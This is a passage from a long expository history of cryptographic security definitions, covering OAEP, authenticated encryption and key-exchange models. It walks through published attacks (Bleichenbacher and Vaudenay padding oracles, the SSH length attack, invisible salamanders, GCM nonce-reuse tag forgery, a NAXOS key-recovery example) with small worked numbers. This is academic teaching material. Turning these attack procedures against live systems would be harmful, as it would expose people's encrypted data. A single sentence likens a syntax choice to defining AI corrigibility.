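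Bellare and colleagues pointed out that PKCS #1 encryption fails even IND-CCA1. The CCA2 definition, by then seven years old, assumes an adversary with the unrealistic power to see complete decryptions. Such an adversary can work out whether each decryption has the right format, so a scheme that withstands it also withstands an adversary that learns only this from error messages. The definition therefore covered the error-message attack before anyone had described it.

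### OAEP and its proof

Bleichenbacher recommended a replacement that was already available. Bellare and Rogaway had introduced OAEP, or optimal asymmetric encryption padding, in 1994, and version 2 of PKCS #1 adopted it. The sender adds zeros to the message m, picks a random string r and uses two public hash functions, G and H, to compute

s = (m followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r)
t = r ⊕ H(s),

where ⊕ combines two strings as the one-time pad combines message and key. The sender then encrypts s and t together with RSA. The receiver reverses these steps and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros don't reappear.

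Bellare and Rogaway worked in the random-oracle model, which treats the hash functions G and H as random functions that anyone can query, but only one input at a time. They also introduced plaintext awareness, the property that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside. To make "knowing" precise, they required an extractor, an algorithm that works out the message from the public key and the adversary's queries to G and H. Decryption requests would then be useless to the adversary, because it would already know the answers.

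The 1994 definition of plaintext awareness was too weak to imply IND-CCA2. It covered an adversary that starts with only the public key, but a CCA2 adversary also has the target ciphertext. Someone else made that ciphertext, so the extractor never saw the hash queries used to make it, and the adversary might be able to build a new ciphertext from it. Birkett and Dent (2013) note that the original definition sufficed only for IND-CCA1. In 1998, Bellare and colleagues strengthened it by letting the adversary obtain ciphertexts from outside while hiding the corresponding hash queries from the extractor. They proved that this stronger form implies IND-CCA2.

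The converse is false. If one adds a random ciphertext to the public key of an IND-CCA2 scheme, the scheme remains secure, but an adversary can output that ciphertext without knowing what it contains.

The proof for OAEP was older than the repaired definition of plaintext awareness, but Bellare and colleagues still listed OAEP among the plaintext-aware schemes, and Bleichenbacher cited plaintext awareness when he recommended OAEP. In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup found a gap in the proof that OAEP resists CCA2 attacks with any trapdoor permutation, the kind of reversible function that RSA provides. He also showed that no standard reduction could close the gap.

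Suppose a permutation leaves s readable and hides t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of t. It may still be hard to reverse, because t remains secret. An adversary can flip some message bits inside s, compute which bits of H(s) change as a result, and flip those bits of t. The receiver then recovers the original r and finds the zeros intact, but the message has changed.

A second group proved that OAEP is secure if nobody can feasibly recover even s from the ciphertext. For RSA, this follows from the usual assumption that RSA is hard to reverse, so OAEP with RSA needed no change. However, the corrected proof gives a much weaker guarantee than people had believed. It turns an attack that succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰ into a method of reversing RSA that succeeds with probability of roughly 2⁻⁴⁰. *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* (Boldyreva, 2009) pointed out that the guaranteed security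 is therefore not very high at practical key sizes. *On the Security of Padding-Based Encryption Schemes* (Kiltz and Pietrzak) showed that no scheme of this type can have a black-box security proof without random oracles, even if the trapdoor permutation is ideal.

A correct proof also doesn't protect a careless implementation. The CCA2 game treats decryption as a single step that returns a message or a rejection, but an OAEP program decrypts in stages. An attacker who can tell which stage failed may need far fewer requests than Bleichenbacher's attack did.

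### Cramer–Shoup and current standards

In 1998, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published the first efficient scheme with a proof of IND-CCA2 security that relied on a standard assumption and no random oracles. They added two things to the ElGamal ciphertext: a second base raised to the sender's random exponent, and a check value that depends on the rest of the ciphertext. The receiver uses the private key to test the check value before decrypting. An attacker who doubles the encrypted message, as in the example with 23, would need a new check value and can't feasibly compute one. The ciphertexts are twice as long as ElGamal's.

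Birkett and Dent describe IND-CCA2 as the preferred definition, but standards have been slow to abandon schemes that fail it. Although RSA-OAEP is part of PKCS #1 and several other standards, TLS, the successor to SSL, kept the old PKCS #1 format for sending secrets under RSA. Researchers kept finding implementations vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack for about twenty years. TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key exchange, as *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) recounts, and browsers and servers now agree on a key by a form of Diffie and Hellman's method instead of sending an encrypted one. CCA2 security has also become a design goal for new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

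## Authenticated encryption and the protocol failures that shaped it

Protocols such as TLS use public-key methods mainly at the start of a connection, when the two sides agree on a secret key. They then protect the data with symmetric encryption, which is much faster and uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Authenticated encryption provides the two properties both sides need: privacy, so that nobody else can read the data, and authenticity, so that nobody else can alter or forge it.

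By the late 1990s cryptographers had definitions for both privacy and authenticity. They had adapted IND-CPA, the privacy definition, to shared keys. Without a public key the adversary can't encrypt anything itself, so the game encrypts messages for it on request. The definition of authenticity was built on the message authentication code, or MAC, which computes a short tag from a key and a message. The sender attaches the tag, and the receiver recomputes it and rejects the message if the two differ. In the MAC game the adversary can get tags for any messages it likes, and it wins if it produces a valid tag for a new message.

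Nobody defined the combination of privacy and authenticity until 2000, although practitioners had been building it for decades. Rogaway thinks the main reason is that nobody noticed there was anything to define. People assumed that anyone who wanted both could simply do both, but there are several ways to do that, and some fail. Nobody could state that a method worked until someone had defined what it was supposed to do. Rogaway thinks theorists could have had the definition ten or twenty years earlier if they had studied what practitioners were trying to build.

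### Three ways to combine encryption and authentication

In *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, Krawczyk (2001) pointed out that three popular internet protocols each combined encryption and authentication in a different order.

| Method | What the sender transmits | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate-then-encrypt | an encryption of the message together with its tag | SSL |
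| Encrypt-then-authenticate | the ciphertext and a tag of the ciphertext | IPSec |
| Encrypt-and-authenticate | the ciphertext and a tag of the message | SSH |

Bellare and Namprempre (2000), in *Authenticated Encryption*, had analysed the same three methods. They asked which are safe for every pairing of an IND-CPA encryption scheme with a MAC whose tags nobody can forge, a problem called generic composition. They also distinguished two kinds of authenticity. Integrity of plaintexts means that the receiver never accepts a message the sender didn't send. Integrity of ciphertexts, a stronger requirement, means that the receiver never accepts a ciphertext the sender didn't produce. Flipping a ciphertext's useless bit, which was enough to win the CCA2 game, violates only integrity of ciphertexts.

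Only encrypt-then-authenticate turned out to be safe for every pair of secure encryption scheme and secure MAC. With encrypt-and-authenticate, an eavesdropper can often tell when the same message is sent twice, even though the ciphertexts differ, because many MACs give a message the same tag each time.

Krawczyk's counterexample defeats both of the other methods, even with a perfect MAC that leaks nothing. His encryption scheme replaces each 0 in the message with 00 and each 1 with either 01 or 10, then encrypts the result with a one-time pad. The receiver removes the pad, decodes the pairs, and rejects the message if any pair is 11, which has no meaning.

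Suppose the attacker flips both bits of one encrypted pair. If the message bit was 1, the pair changes from 01 to 10 or the reverse, which still decodes to 1, so the tag is still correct and the receiver accepts the message. If the message bit was 0, the pair changes from 00 to 11 and the receiver rejects it. The attacker learns the bit by watching whether the receiver accepts. Someone who can do this each time a user logs in can recover the password one bit at a time. The attack works even though the encryption has Shannon's perfect secrecy and the attacker never forges a message. It fails under encrypt-then-authenticate, because any change to the ciphertext invalidates the tag whatever the message was.

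This didn't mean that anyone could read SSL traffic, because Krawczyk also proved that authenticate-then-encrypt is safe with the two kinds of encryption SSL used, stream ciphers and a blockcipher in CBC mode. He warned that this safety was fragile, because a small and apparently harmless change to the encryption could ruin it.

In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed how much could depend on one such detail. In CBC mode, the sender combines each message block with the previous ciphertext block before applying the blockcipher. If D is the blockcipher's decryption, the receiver recovers block i as

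Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁.

Most messages don't fill their last block, so the sender pads them. Under one common rule, the sender adds the bytes 01, 02 02, or 03 03 03, and so on, depending on how much space is left. An SSL receiver checked the padding before it checked the tag, and Krawczyk's proof did not cover padding.

To decrypt a ciphertext block C, Vaudenay's attacker puts another block R in front of it and sends both to a receiver that reports bad padding. The receiver decrypts C to D(C) and XORs it with R. The attacker tries different values for the last byte of R until the receiver stops reporting bad padding, which almost always means that the last byte of the result is 01. If R then ends in the hexadecimal byte 5A, D(C) must end in 5B, because 5B ⊕ 5A = 01. If the ciphertext block that originally preceded C ended in 3F, the message byte was 5B ⊕ 3F = 64, the letter "d". The attacker then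 aims for a result ending in 02 02 to find the byte before it. Each byte takes about 128 attempts on average, so a 16-byte block takes about 2,000.

Like Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA, this one requires knowing only whether each decrypted message has the correct format. It was harder to carry out against a live TLS connection, because the server encrypted its error messages and ended the session after the first error.

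### The nonce-based definition

The first definitions of authenticated encryption kept the older syntax, in which the encryption algorithm takes a key and a message and flips its own coins. In the late 1990s this had seemed to Rogaway the only reasonable way to formalise symmetric encryption. He came to prefer a different syntax, in which encryption is deterministic and takes four inputs:

C = E(K, N, A, M).

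K is the key and M is the message. N is a nonce, a value the sender uses only once, such as a counter, which replaces the coin flips. A is associated data, which the scheme authenticates but doesn't encrypt. Network packets need this because routers must read the address, but nobody should be able to change it. Practitioners had long recognised that need before *Authenticated-Encryption with Associated-Data* formalised it. The ciphertext, C, is longer than the message by a fixed number of bits, τ. Decryption takes K, N, A and C, and returns either the message or ⊥, which signals rejection.

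The adversary has to tell two games apart.

- **Real game.** The game picks a random key. The adversary can submit any (N, A, M) for encryption and any (N, A, C) for decryption, and it gets the true answers.
- **Ideal game.** Each encryption request returns random bits, as many as the real ciphertext would have. Every decryption request returns ⊥.

The adversary's advantage is again the difference between the probabilities that it outputs 1 in the two games, and this one number covers both goals. If ciphertexts reveal something about their messages, the adversary can tell them from random bits. If it can forge a ciphertext, it submits the forgery and checks whether the response is ⊥.

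Two restrictions on the adversary rule out trivial wins. It may not ask to decrypt a ciphertext that it got from an encryption request with the same nonce and associated data, since the real game would return the message. It also may not use the same nonce in two encryption requests, since the scheme need not be secure when a nonce repeats.

Two schemes with this syntax, CCM and GCM, soon became standards of NIST, the US standards agency. By 2012 Wi-Fi networks were using CCM.

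The change of syntax also changed the conclusions about generic composition. In *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton argued that Bellare and Namprempre's theorem covers only encryption that generates its own randomness, whereas CBC mode in practice takes its starting value, called the IV, as an input. Many people had read the theorem more broadly, to mean that encrypt-then-authenticate always works and the other orders don't.

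The ISO 19772 standard included an encrypt-then-authenticate scheme and cited the theorem in support. But the standard didn't require a random IV, and its tag didn't cover the IV. In CBC mode, flipping a bit of the IV flips the same bit of the first message block. The digits 1 and 9 differ by one bit in ordinary text encoding, so an attacker could change a payment of 100 to 900 in that block without invalidating the tag. ISO began to revise the standard after the criticism.

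Namprempre and colleagues then examined 160 ways of building a nonce-based scheme from IV-based encryption and a MAC. Eight were secure whenever the encryption and the MAC were both sound, and some of those resemble the supposedly unsafe authenticate-then-encrypt. Two had weaker guarantees, 148 were meaningless or wrong, and two could be neither proved secure nor broken until later work found counterexamples. The count of eight depends on a syntactic requirement that decryption reject any ciphertext that encryption could not have produced. Without it, only two of the eight remain secure. A similar syntactic detail had made an earlier theorem of Rogaway's on generic composition false for the definition he had used.

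### Dual Counter Mode

Soon after the first definitions appeared, Charanjit Jutla found a way to provide both privacy and authenticity with little more computation than privacy alone requires. Other fast schemes followed, and in 2001 the US National Security Agency submitted its own, Dual Counter Mode, to NIST. The agency had reportedly spent 18 months on it.

Rogaway broke the scheme while reading its specification. He said in 2004 that the attack took less than a day, in 2012 that it took a couple of hours and in 2019 that it took minutes. Others broke it almost as fast. Hettinga (2001), in *NSA's new mode of operation broken in less than 24 hours*, forwarded a summary by David Wagner, who had analysed the scheme with Pompiliu Donescu and Virgil Gligor. They found that both variants provided neither secrecy nor integrity under chosen-plaintext attack, and they didn't think the scheme was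 worth repairing.

Rogaway says that he isn't a skilled codebreaker and that he succeeded because he understood the definition and the agency's designers evidently did not. The game specifies what an attacker should try: request some encryptions, then look for any new ciphertext that the receiver would accept. He adds that the first person to define a complicated goal usually breaks the existing protocols for it easily. The story is good evidence that a definition helps, but Rogaway had also just helped design a competing scheme, and so had Gligor and Donescu, so they all knew where such designs go wrong.

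Cryptographers could use a definition to expose a bad scheme quickly, but the definition didn't show them what it left out. The later failures occurred in schemes that met an accepted definition. In some cases, attackers had a capability that the game didn't give the adversary, and in others, users relied on a security property that the game didn't test. In one case, the syntax itself was wrong.

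### A missing capability: fragments in SSH

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. In 2002 Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Namprempre found a flaw in how SSH chose its IVs, and proved that several repaired versions met a definition of authenticated encryption suited to the protocol. SSH used the risky encrypt-and-authenticate order, but its tags covered a packet counter as well as the message, so they didn't reveal when a message was repeated.

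In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson published an attack on SSH that also worked against one of the versions with a security proof. It exploits the first 32 bits of each packet, which hold the packet's encrypted length. The receiver has to decrypt the length to find the end of the packet, and only then can it check the tag.

1. The attacker records a ciphertext block that it wants to read, and later sends that block to the receiver as the start of a new packet.
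2. The receiver decrypts the block, treats its first 32 bits as a length, and waits for that much data.
3. The attacker sends more data in small pieces until the receiver checks the tag, finds it wrong and closes the connection.
4. The amount of data sent reveals the 32 bits. SSH used CBC mode, so the attacker combines them with ciphertext blocks it has already seen to get the first 32 bits of the original message block.

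OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, limited the attack by checking whether the length was plausible. The length had to be at most about 2¹⁸ bytes, so its first 14 bits had to be zero. It also had to fit a whole number of 16-byte blocks, which fixed 4 more bits. OpenSSH reacted differently depending on which check failed, so the attack could recover 14 bits of a block with probability 2⁻¹⁴, about 1 in 16,000, and 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸, about 1 in 262,000. Each attempt ended the connection, so the danger was greatest for data sent repeatedly, such as a password in an automated login.

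Those probabilities are small, but they are much better than guessing, and a security proof is supposed to rule that out. Nobody found an error in the 2002 proof. However, its game only let the adversary submit complete ciphertexts and receive complete answers. Real networks deliver data in fragments, so a real attacker could send part of a ciphertext and see whether the receiver was still waiting for more.

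Paterson and Watson (2010) proved that SSH resists this kind of attack if it uses counter mode instead of CBC. In 2012 Alexandra Boldyreva, Jean Paul Degabriele, Paterson and Martijn Stam wrote a general definition for encryption when ciphertexts arrive in fragments. In their definition, the decryption algorithm stores what has arrived so far and processes each new fragment on arrival. With this definition they could also state other goals, such as hiding where one ciphertext ends and the next begins.

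### A missing goal: one ciphertext, two keys

Facebook's encrypted chats let a recipient report an abusive message. Because Facebook can't read the chats, it needs evidence that the sender sent what the recipient reports. For text, each ciphertext served as a commitment, so the sender couldn't later open it as a different message. For attachments, the sender encrypted the file with GCM and sent the key in a message.

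In 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis, Paul Grubbs, Thomas Ristenpart and Joanne Woodage showed how a sender could keep an abusive picture out of a recipient's report. The sender prepares one GCM ciphertext that decrypts to an abusive picture under one key and a harmless picture under another, then sends it twice, each time with a different key. The recipient sees both pictures and reports them. Facebook's reporting system treated the two attachments as duplicates because their ciphertexts were identical, and kept only the harmless one. The researchers used a photograph of a salamander as the abusive picture, so this is called the invisible salamanders attack.

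Finding such a ciphertext is easy because of how GCM computes its tag. Here is a small version for two ciphertext blocks c₁ and c₂, with arithmetic modulo 11:

tag = s + c₁h² + c₂h.

The number h depends on the key, and s depends on the key and the nonce. Suppose that one key gives s = 3 and h = 2, another gives s = 1 and h = 3, and the sender wants c₁ to be 5. The two tags are then

3 + 5 × 4 + 2c₂ and 1 + 5 × 9 + 3c₂.

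The two tags match modulo 11 when c₂ = 10, where both equal 10. Real GCM uses 128-bit blocks and a different arithmetic, but the sender still solves one equation with one unknown. The sender uses one block to make the tags match and can choose all the others. To make both decryptions work as pictures, the sender uses the parts of an image file that viewing programs skip.

GCM meets the nonce-based definition despite the attack. The definition's game uses a random, secret key, which suits two people protecting their messages from an outsider. In the attack, the sender is dishonest and chooses both keys. The definition did not limit how many keys could open a ciphertext, though many designers had assumed that only one could.

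In the new game, the adversary chooses two different keys K and K′, a nonce and associated data for each key, and one ciphertext C. It wins if C decrypts successfully under both keys, and its advantage is its probability of winning. A scheme is key-committing if it resists every feasible adversary in this game. Bellare and Viet Tung Hoang (2022) defined stronger versions, in which the ciphertext commits the sender to the nonce, the associated data and the message as well.

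Key commitment also matters for secrecy. Julia Len, Grubbs and Ristenpart (2021) considered servers that derive the key from a user's password. An attacker can build one ciphertext that decrypts under the keys of many likely passwords and send it to the server. If the server accepts it, the user's password is one of those, and if not, the attacker can rule them all out. This takes far fewer requests than trying passwords one at a time.

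### Reused nonces

The rule against repeating a nonce removes a trivial win from the game, but in practice senders do repeat them, usually by mistake. In the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, published in 2017, an attacker replays part of the connection set-up, which makes a device reset its nonce counter and repeat earlier nonces. Fresh nonces are hard to guarantee in some systems, for example when several machines share a key.

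GCM fails badly when this happens. Two messages encrypted with the same nonce leak their differences, as with a reused one-time pad, and the tags leak the number h. In the small version above, suppose the first key also encrypts a second message with the same nonce, and the ciphertext blocks are 1 and 4. The tag is 3 + 1 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 15, or 4 modulo 11. The first tag was 10. Both contain the same s, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

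10 − 4 = (5 − 1)h² + (10 − 4)h.

The only solution modulo 11 is h = 2. An attacker who knows h can work out s and forge tags for that nonce.

Misuse-resistant authenticated encryption, or MRAE, lets the adversary repeat nonces as long as it doesn't repeat a whole triple (N, A, M). The game is otherwise the same as before. SIV, one of the eight secure combinations, was designed to meet this definition. It computes a tag from the nonce, associated data and message, and uses the tag as the IV for encryption, so the IV still changes if a sender repeats a nonce with a different message.

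Rogaway points out that any MRAE scheme has to read the whole message before it outputs the first bit of ciphertext. If the beginning of the ciphertext didn't depend on the end of the message, an adversary could encrypt two messages that differ only in their last bit, using the same nonce. The two ciphertexts would always start the same way in the real game, but only by chance in the ideal game. So a small device can't encrypt a message too long for its memory, and no part of a live video can be sent until the whole video has been recorded.

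### The wrong syntax: online encryption

Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks proposed a compromise security definition in 2012, which Rogaway calls OAE1. It was meant to allow online encryption, in which the sender outputs ciphertext while still reading the message, and to limit the damage from repeated nonces. Two years later, the designers of a dozen entries in CAESAR, a competition for authenticated encryption schemes, claimed that their schemes met it.

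OAE1 fixes a block length n, typically 128 bits. It compares a scheme with an ideal object that encrypts each block in a way that depends only on that block and the ones before it, then adds a random-looking tag at the end. Rogaway and three colleagues identified five faults in this definition in 2015.

- **Unexpected attacks.** A scheme can meet OAE1 and still reveal a secret if an attacker chooses what comes before it and nonces repeat. With 16-byte blocks, the attacker first chooses 15 bytes, so that the first secret byte completes the block. It then encrypts the same 15 bytes followed by each of the 256 possible bytes, and sees which ciphertext block matches. Adding the recovered byte to its guess, it moves on to the next. A 16-byte secret takes about 4,000 requests at most.
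- **The wrong block length.** People want online encryption because of limits on memory or delay. Those limits depend on the user's device and have nothing to do with the block length of the cipher inside the scheme.
- **Decryption isn't online.** The receiver has to hold back everything until it has checked the final tag. It is hard to think of a sender that can't store the message and a receiver that can.
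- **Only some lengths count.** The definition covers messages that fill a whole number of blocks, and leaves open what a scheme achieves when it pads the others.
- **The ideal isn't ideal.** A scheme can do better than the object that OAE1 uses as its standard.

The first fault might affect any online scheme, and Rogaway doesn't consider it the worst. Most of the others come from the syntax, in which encryption takes a complete message and returns a complete ciphertext. A definition with this syntax can't describe a receiver that checks data as it arrives, whatever powers it gives the adversary.

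The replacement, OAE2, therefore splits encryption into three new algorithms. The user divides the message into segments M₁, …, Mₘ of any lengths. The first algorithm sets up a small internal state from the key and nonce, the second encrypts each segment before the last and updates the state, and the third encrypts the last segment. Each ciphertext segment carries τ extra bits, so the receiver can check it on arrival. If someone alters a segment, decryption fails for that segment and all later ones.

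In the ideal game, a random function f encrypts each segment, with a fresh, independent f for every different history:

C₁ = f_N(M₁), C₂ = f_{N,M₁}(M₂), C₃ = f_{N,M₁,M₂}(M₃),

and so on. Each f turns different segments into different ciphertexts. The last segment gets a function with its own extra label, so that an attacker can't cut a message short and pass off the result as complete. The adversary may repeat nonces as it likes. If two messages share a nonce and their first few segments, the ciphertexts match for those segments, and that much leakage is unavoidable for online encryption.

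Practitioners had again come up with the idea first. Netflix had already published a protocol that did virtually the same thing, and earlier academic work contained related schemes.

A definition of corrigibility would similarly have to choose a syntax. If it treated an AI model as a function that takes one prompt and returns one answer, it couldn't describe an order to stop that arrives halfway through a long task.

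### Standards in 2025 and 2026

Authenticated encryption now has many definitions, so a designer has to know which ones a scheme meets. In May 2025 the Internet Research Task Force, which studies long-term questions for internet standards, published RFC 9771, Andrey Bozhko's catalogue of the properties such schemes can have. It gives standard names to key commitment, resistance to nonce misuse and several other properties beyond basic privacy and authenticity, so that protocol designers can specify which ones they need.

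NIST has continued to standardise the basic kind as well. In August 2025 it published a standard for small devices based on Ascon, a design that had also competed in CAESAR. Senders using it must still choose a new nonce for every message. NIST also began revising its GCM standard that year.

A more ambitious NIST project is the accordion, a cipher that scrambles a message of almost any length as if it were a single block. Changing one bit of the ciphertext scrambles the entire decrypted message, so a sender can get authenticity by adding zeros before encryption for the receiver to check after decryption, as in OAEP. If the sender repeats a nonce, an eavesdropper learns only whether two whole inputs were the same. The accordion has to process the whole message before it outputs any ciphertext, so it can't provide online encryption. At the start of 2026, NIST had not finished the accordion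 or the GCM revision.

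## Rival definitions of secure key exchange

Authenticated encryption needs a key that both sides already share, and a key exchange protocol supplies it. Two parties who know each other's public keys, or share a password, send a few messages and each compute the same session key, which protects one conversation. The adversary controls the network and can read, alter, delay, replay or drop any message.

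Cryptographers have never settled on a definition of secure key exchange, though most settled on IND-CCA2 for public-key encryption. In *Falsifiability, Composability, and Comparability of Game-based Security Models for Key Exchange Protocols* (2024), Brzuska, Cremers and colleagues compared 19 earlier models with a new one of their own and said there need not be a single best model.

### The 1993 game

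Bellare and Rogaway gave the first definition in *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution* (1993), and blamed the earlier lack of a definition for the spread of incorrect protocols. Rogaway had met the problem at IBM, where security staff kept talking about a system called Kerberos but nobody could explain to him what problem it solved. He assumed that they had a real problem and tried to define it.

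A party may hold many conversations at once, so the game lets each party run any number of sessions. In the version Rogaway described in 2004, the adversary can make four kinds of query.

- **Send** delivers a message of the adversary's choice to a session and returns the reply. All traffic passes through this query.
- **Reveal** returns the key of a finished session, since the loss of one session key shouldn't endanger the others.
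- **Corrupt** returns a party's long-term keys and the private state of its sessions.
- **Test** returns either the real key of a finished session (game 1) or a random key (game 0).

The adversary has to tell the two games apart, and its advantage is the usual difference between two probabilities.

Without a further rule, every protocol would fail, because the adversary could test a session and also reveal its key, reveal the same key from the partner session at the other end, or corrupt the session's owner. The adversary's success therefore counts only if the tested session is fresh. A session stops being fresh if the adversary reveals its key or its partner's key, or corrupts either party.

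Plain Diffie–Hellman key exchange fails even with this rule. Alice sends gˣ, Bob sends gʸ, and both compute gˣʸ. An adversary can pick its own z, send gᶻ to Alice in Bob's name, and compute her key as (gˣ)ᶻ. Her session is fresh, so this counts as a win for the adversary.

### Repairs to the game

Bellare and Rogaway published a second version in 1995, and Charles Rackoff soon found that it didn't guarantee security for certain applications that use the session key. They traced the fault to the rule that Test be the adversary's last query.

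A hypothetical protocol shows how such a rule can hide a weakness. Suppose a party with a session key replies "correct" to anyone who sends it that key. Before Test, the adversary can only guess the key, and after Test the old rule lets it send nothing, so the reply never helps it. But suppose Alice uses the key as a one-time pad to encrypt either "attack" or "retreat". An eavesdropper can combine the ciphertext with each possible order to get two candidate keys, send one to Alice, and learn the order from her response. If the game lets the adversary continue after Test, it can send the tested key to Alice and win by checking whether she replies "correct". Bellare and Rogaway removed the restriction.

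Bellare and Rogaway had trouble deciding which two sessions are partners. In 1993 they used matching conversations, where each session received what the other sent, except perhaps the last message. Rogaway came to think that this focused on something irrelevant. A useless bit in a message causes trouble, as it did in the CCA2 game. If the adversary flips it in transit, both sessions still compute the same key, but their records differ, so they aren't partners, and the adversary is allowed to reveal one session's key and test the other's. *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (2016) describes the general form of this trick as a key-replication attack. In 2017 Yong Li and Sven Schäge used attacks of this kind to expose flaws in several published proofs.

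In the 1995 version, anyone proving a protocol secure could supply a partnering function, which pairs sessions using the record of all messages. A protocol was secure if the proof worked for some such function. Rogaway regretted this almost immediately, because the idea was hard to explain and use. It also made insecurity hard to prove, since a critic needs an attack that works for every possible function. A badly chosen function can even hide an attack. If it makes all sessions partners of one another, the adversary is not allowed to reveal any key, so a protocol that gives related keys to unrelated sessions may count as secure.

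Discussions in 1995 among Bellare, Rogaway, Rackoff and Erez Petrank led to a third way to define partners, which Bellare and Rogaway adopted in a later paper with David Pointcheval. Each session outputs a public session identifier, and two sessions are partners if no other session has the same identifier and each names the other as its peer. This is more intuitive, but the identifier still varies from protocol to protocol, so Brzuska and colleagues group this method with partnering functions. They prefer to call two sessions partners when both have computed the same key. They proved that an attack under this rule also works under any other partnering rule that meets certain soundness conditions.

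### Which secrets may leak

The 1993 game didn't let the adversary learn a session's temporary secrets while leaving the long-term keys safe. Such leaks happen in practice, for example when a random-number generator is poor or someone reads part of a computer's memory. Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk covered them in their 2001 CK model. In *Stronger Security of Authenticated Key Exchange* (2006), LaMacchia, Lauter and Mityagin proposed a rival model, which became known as extended CK, or eCK. The paper appeared at a conference the next year.

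| | CK | eCK |
|---|---|---|
| What a leak contains | the session's state, as specified for each protocol | the random values chosen for the session |
| Leak from the tested session | never allowed | allowed if its owner's long-term key stays secret |
| Theft of the owner's long-term key | allowed once the session has expired | allowed at any time if the session's random values stay secret |

In the eCK model, the adversary may also learn either the long-term key or the ephemeral secret on the partner session's side, but not both. If the tested session has no partner, the peer's long-term key must stay secret, because anyone holding it could impersonate the peer.

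Neither CK nor eCK is stronger than the other. Canetti and Krawczyk proved Diffie–Hellman with signed messages secure in their model, CK, but the protocol fails in eCK. An adversary that learns Alice's secret exponent x can raise Bob's message to that power and get the key. eCK allows this leak from the tested session, which CK forbids. LaMacchia and colleagues added that the protocol can also become vulnerable if its signature scheme isn't safe when the random bits used for signing leak.

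Their protocol, NAXOS, avoids the first problem by mixing the two kinds of secret. Alice has a private key a and a public key A = gᵃ. For each session she picks a random r, computes x by hashing r together with a, and sends X = gˣ. Bob does the same with his keys b and B = gᵇ, and sends Y. Alice's session key is a hash of the two names and three numbers: Yᵃ, Bˣ and Yˣ. Someone who learns only r can't compute x. NAXOS is secure in eCK, where only r leaks.

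But Cremers (2008), in *Session-state Reveal is stronger than Ephemeral Key Reveal*, showed that NAXOS fails if the adversary may ask for session state, as CK allows. A small example, with arithmetic modulo 23 and g = 2, shows one way this can happen. Alice's private key is 3 and Bob's is 4, so their public keys are 8 and 16.

1. Alice's x is 5, so she sends 2⁵ = 9.
2. The attacker picks 7 and answers in Bob's name with 2⁷ = 13.
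3. Alice hashes 13³ = 12, 16⁵ = 6 and 13⁵ = 4. The attacker can compute the 12 as 8⁷ and the 4 as 9⁷, but it lacks the 6.
4. The attacker forwards Alice's 9 to Bob, who starts a session of his own and computes 9⁴ = 6.
5. The attacker asks for the state of Bob's session and reads the 6.

Bob answered Alice's 9 with a number other than the attacker's 13, so the two sessions aren't partners and the request is allowed. The attacker now has Alice's session key without knowing either private key. In eCK it would have received only Bob's random value, which doesn't reveal the 6.

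The attack requires Bob's session state to include the numbers he is about to hash. CK lets whoever analyses the protocol decide what session state includes, and much of the disagreement is about that choice. Ustaoglu (2009) re-examined the two queries in *Comparing SessionStateReveal and EphemeralKeyReveal for Diffie-Hellman protocols*. *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis and Revision of the Two-phase Key Exchange* (2019) cites him for the view that they do essentially the same thing. The 2019 paper analyses the TPM, a security chip that protects keys while the host computer's memory stays exposed, and uses CK because session state better represents what could leak from that memory.

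Cremers also compared the two models with CK-HMQV, a variant Krawczyk wrote for his own protocol. *Formally and Practically Relating the CK, CK-HMQV, and eCK Security Models* (2009) shows that the three are incomparable, partly because they define partnering differently, and gives attacks that each model covers but the other two don't. Cremers also found unreported flaws in published security proofs. *A New Security Model for Authenticated Key Agreement* (Sarr, Elbaz–Vincent and Bajard, 2010) added a strengthened version of eCK.

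### The dispute over HMQV

Krawczyk designed HMQV to replace MQV, an efficient protocol that several standards had adopted without a proof. In 2005 he analysed MQV in the CK model and reported attacks that defeated many of MQV's stated goals. He added hashing to create HMQV and published a proof that it met those goals in the random-oracle model. He also claimed that HMQV was faster, because a party no longer had to check that the numbers it received were valid public keys.

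Alfred Menezes, one of MQV's designers, replied that the missing check made HMQV insecure. For example, the only powers of 22 modulo 23 are 1 and 22. If a party raises 22 to a secret exponent, an attacker who finds out whether the result was 1 or 22 learns whether the exponent is even or odd. In larger groups, an attacker can learn more from similar numbers, and Menezes described attacks that recovered a victim's entire private key. He identified the errors in the proof and questioned how much assurance proofs in this model can give. Krawczyk revised the paper to require the check where the proof needed it.

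These attacks work within the CK model, so they count against Krawczyk's proof but not against the definition. Menezes and Berkant Ustaoglu later found a problem that did come from the definition. HMQV's proof assumes that each party knows from the start whom it is talking to. In some protocols a party learns this only during the exchange. HMQV can run in that setting, but it isn't secure there without changes. A user who knew only that HMQV was "provably secure" could easily have missed that the proof didn't cover this setting.

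### Models built for TLS and Signal

Older versions of TLS failed the standard definitions because of a feature that posed little real danger. Before the key exchange finishes, the two sides send confirmation messages encrypted with the new session key. In the game, an adversary can try to decrypt one of these messages with the key that Test returned, and if that works, the key is real. In 2012 Tibor Jager, Florian Kohlar, Sven Schäge and Jörg Schwenk avoided the problem by defining security for the key exchange and the encrypted channel together.

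TLS 1.3 produces several keys and uses some of them to encrypt later parts of the exchange. Benjamin Dowling, Marc Fischlin, Felix Günther and Douglas Stebila analysed it with a multi-stage model, in which the adversary can test each key separately. If the adversary tests a key that the protocol is about to use, the game makes the protocol continue with whichever key the adversary received, real or random, so the adversary can't tell which it is by trying it on later messages. The model also has a second kind of identifier, which links sessions that have shared part of an exchange but haven't finished it.

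Signal, the messaging protocol also used by WhatsApp, needed a different structure because a conversation can last for years and the protocol keeps replacing its keys as messages go back and forth. In 2016, Katriel Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and three colleagues derived an abstract description of the protocol from Signal's code and adapted the multi-stage model so that the stages form a tree. Their freshness rules differ between kinds of key. The rules also express a goal that a single short session can't have: after an attacker has copied one side's secrets, the two people regain secrecy once they have exchanged new ones.

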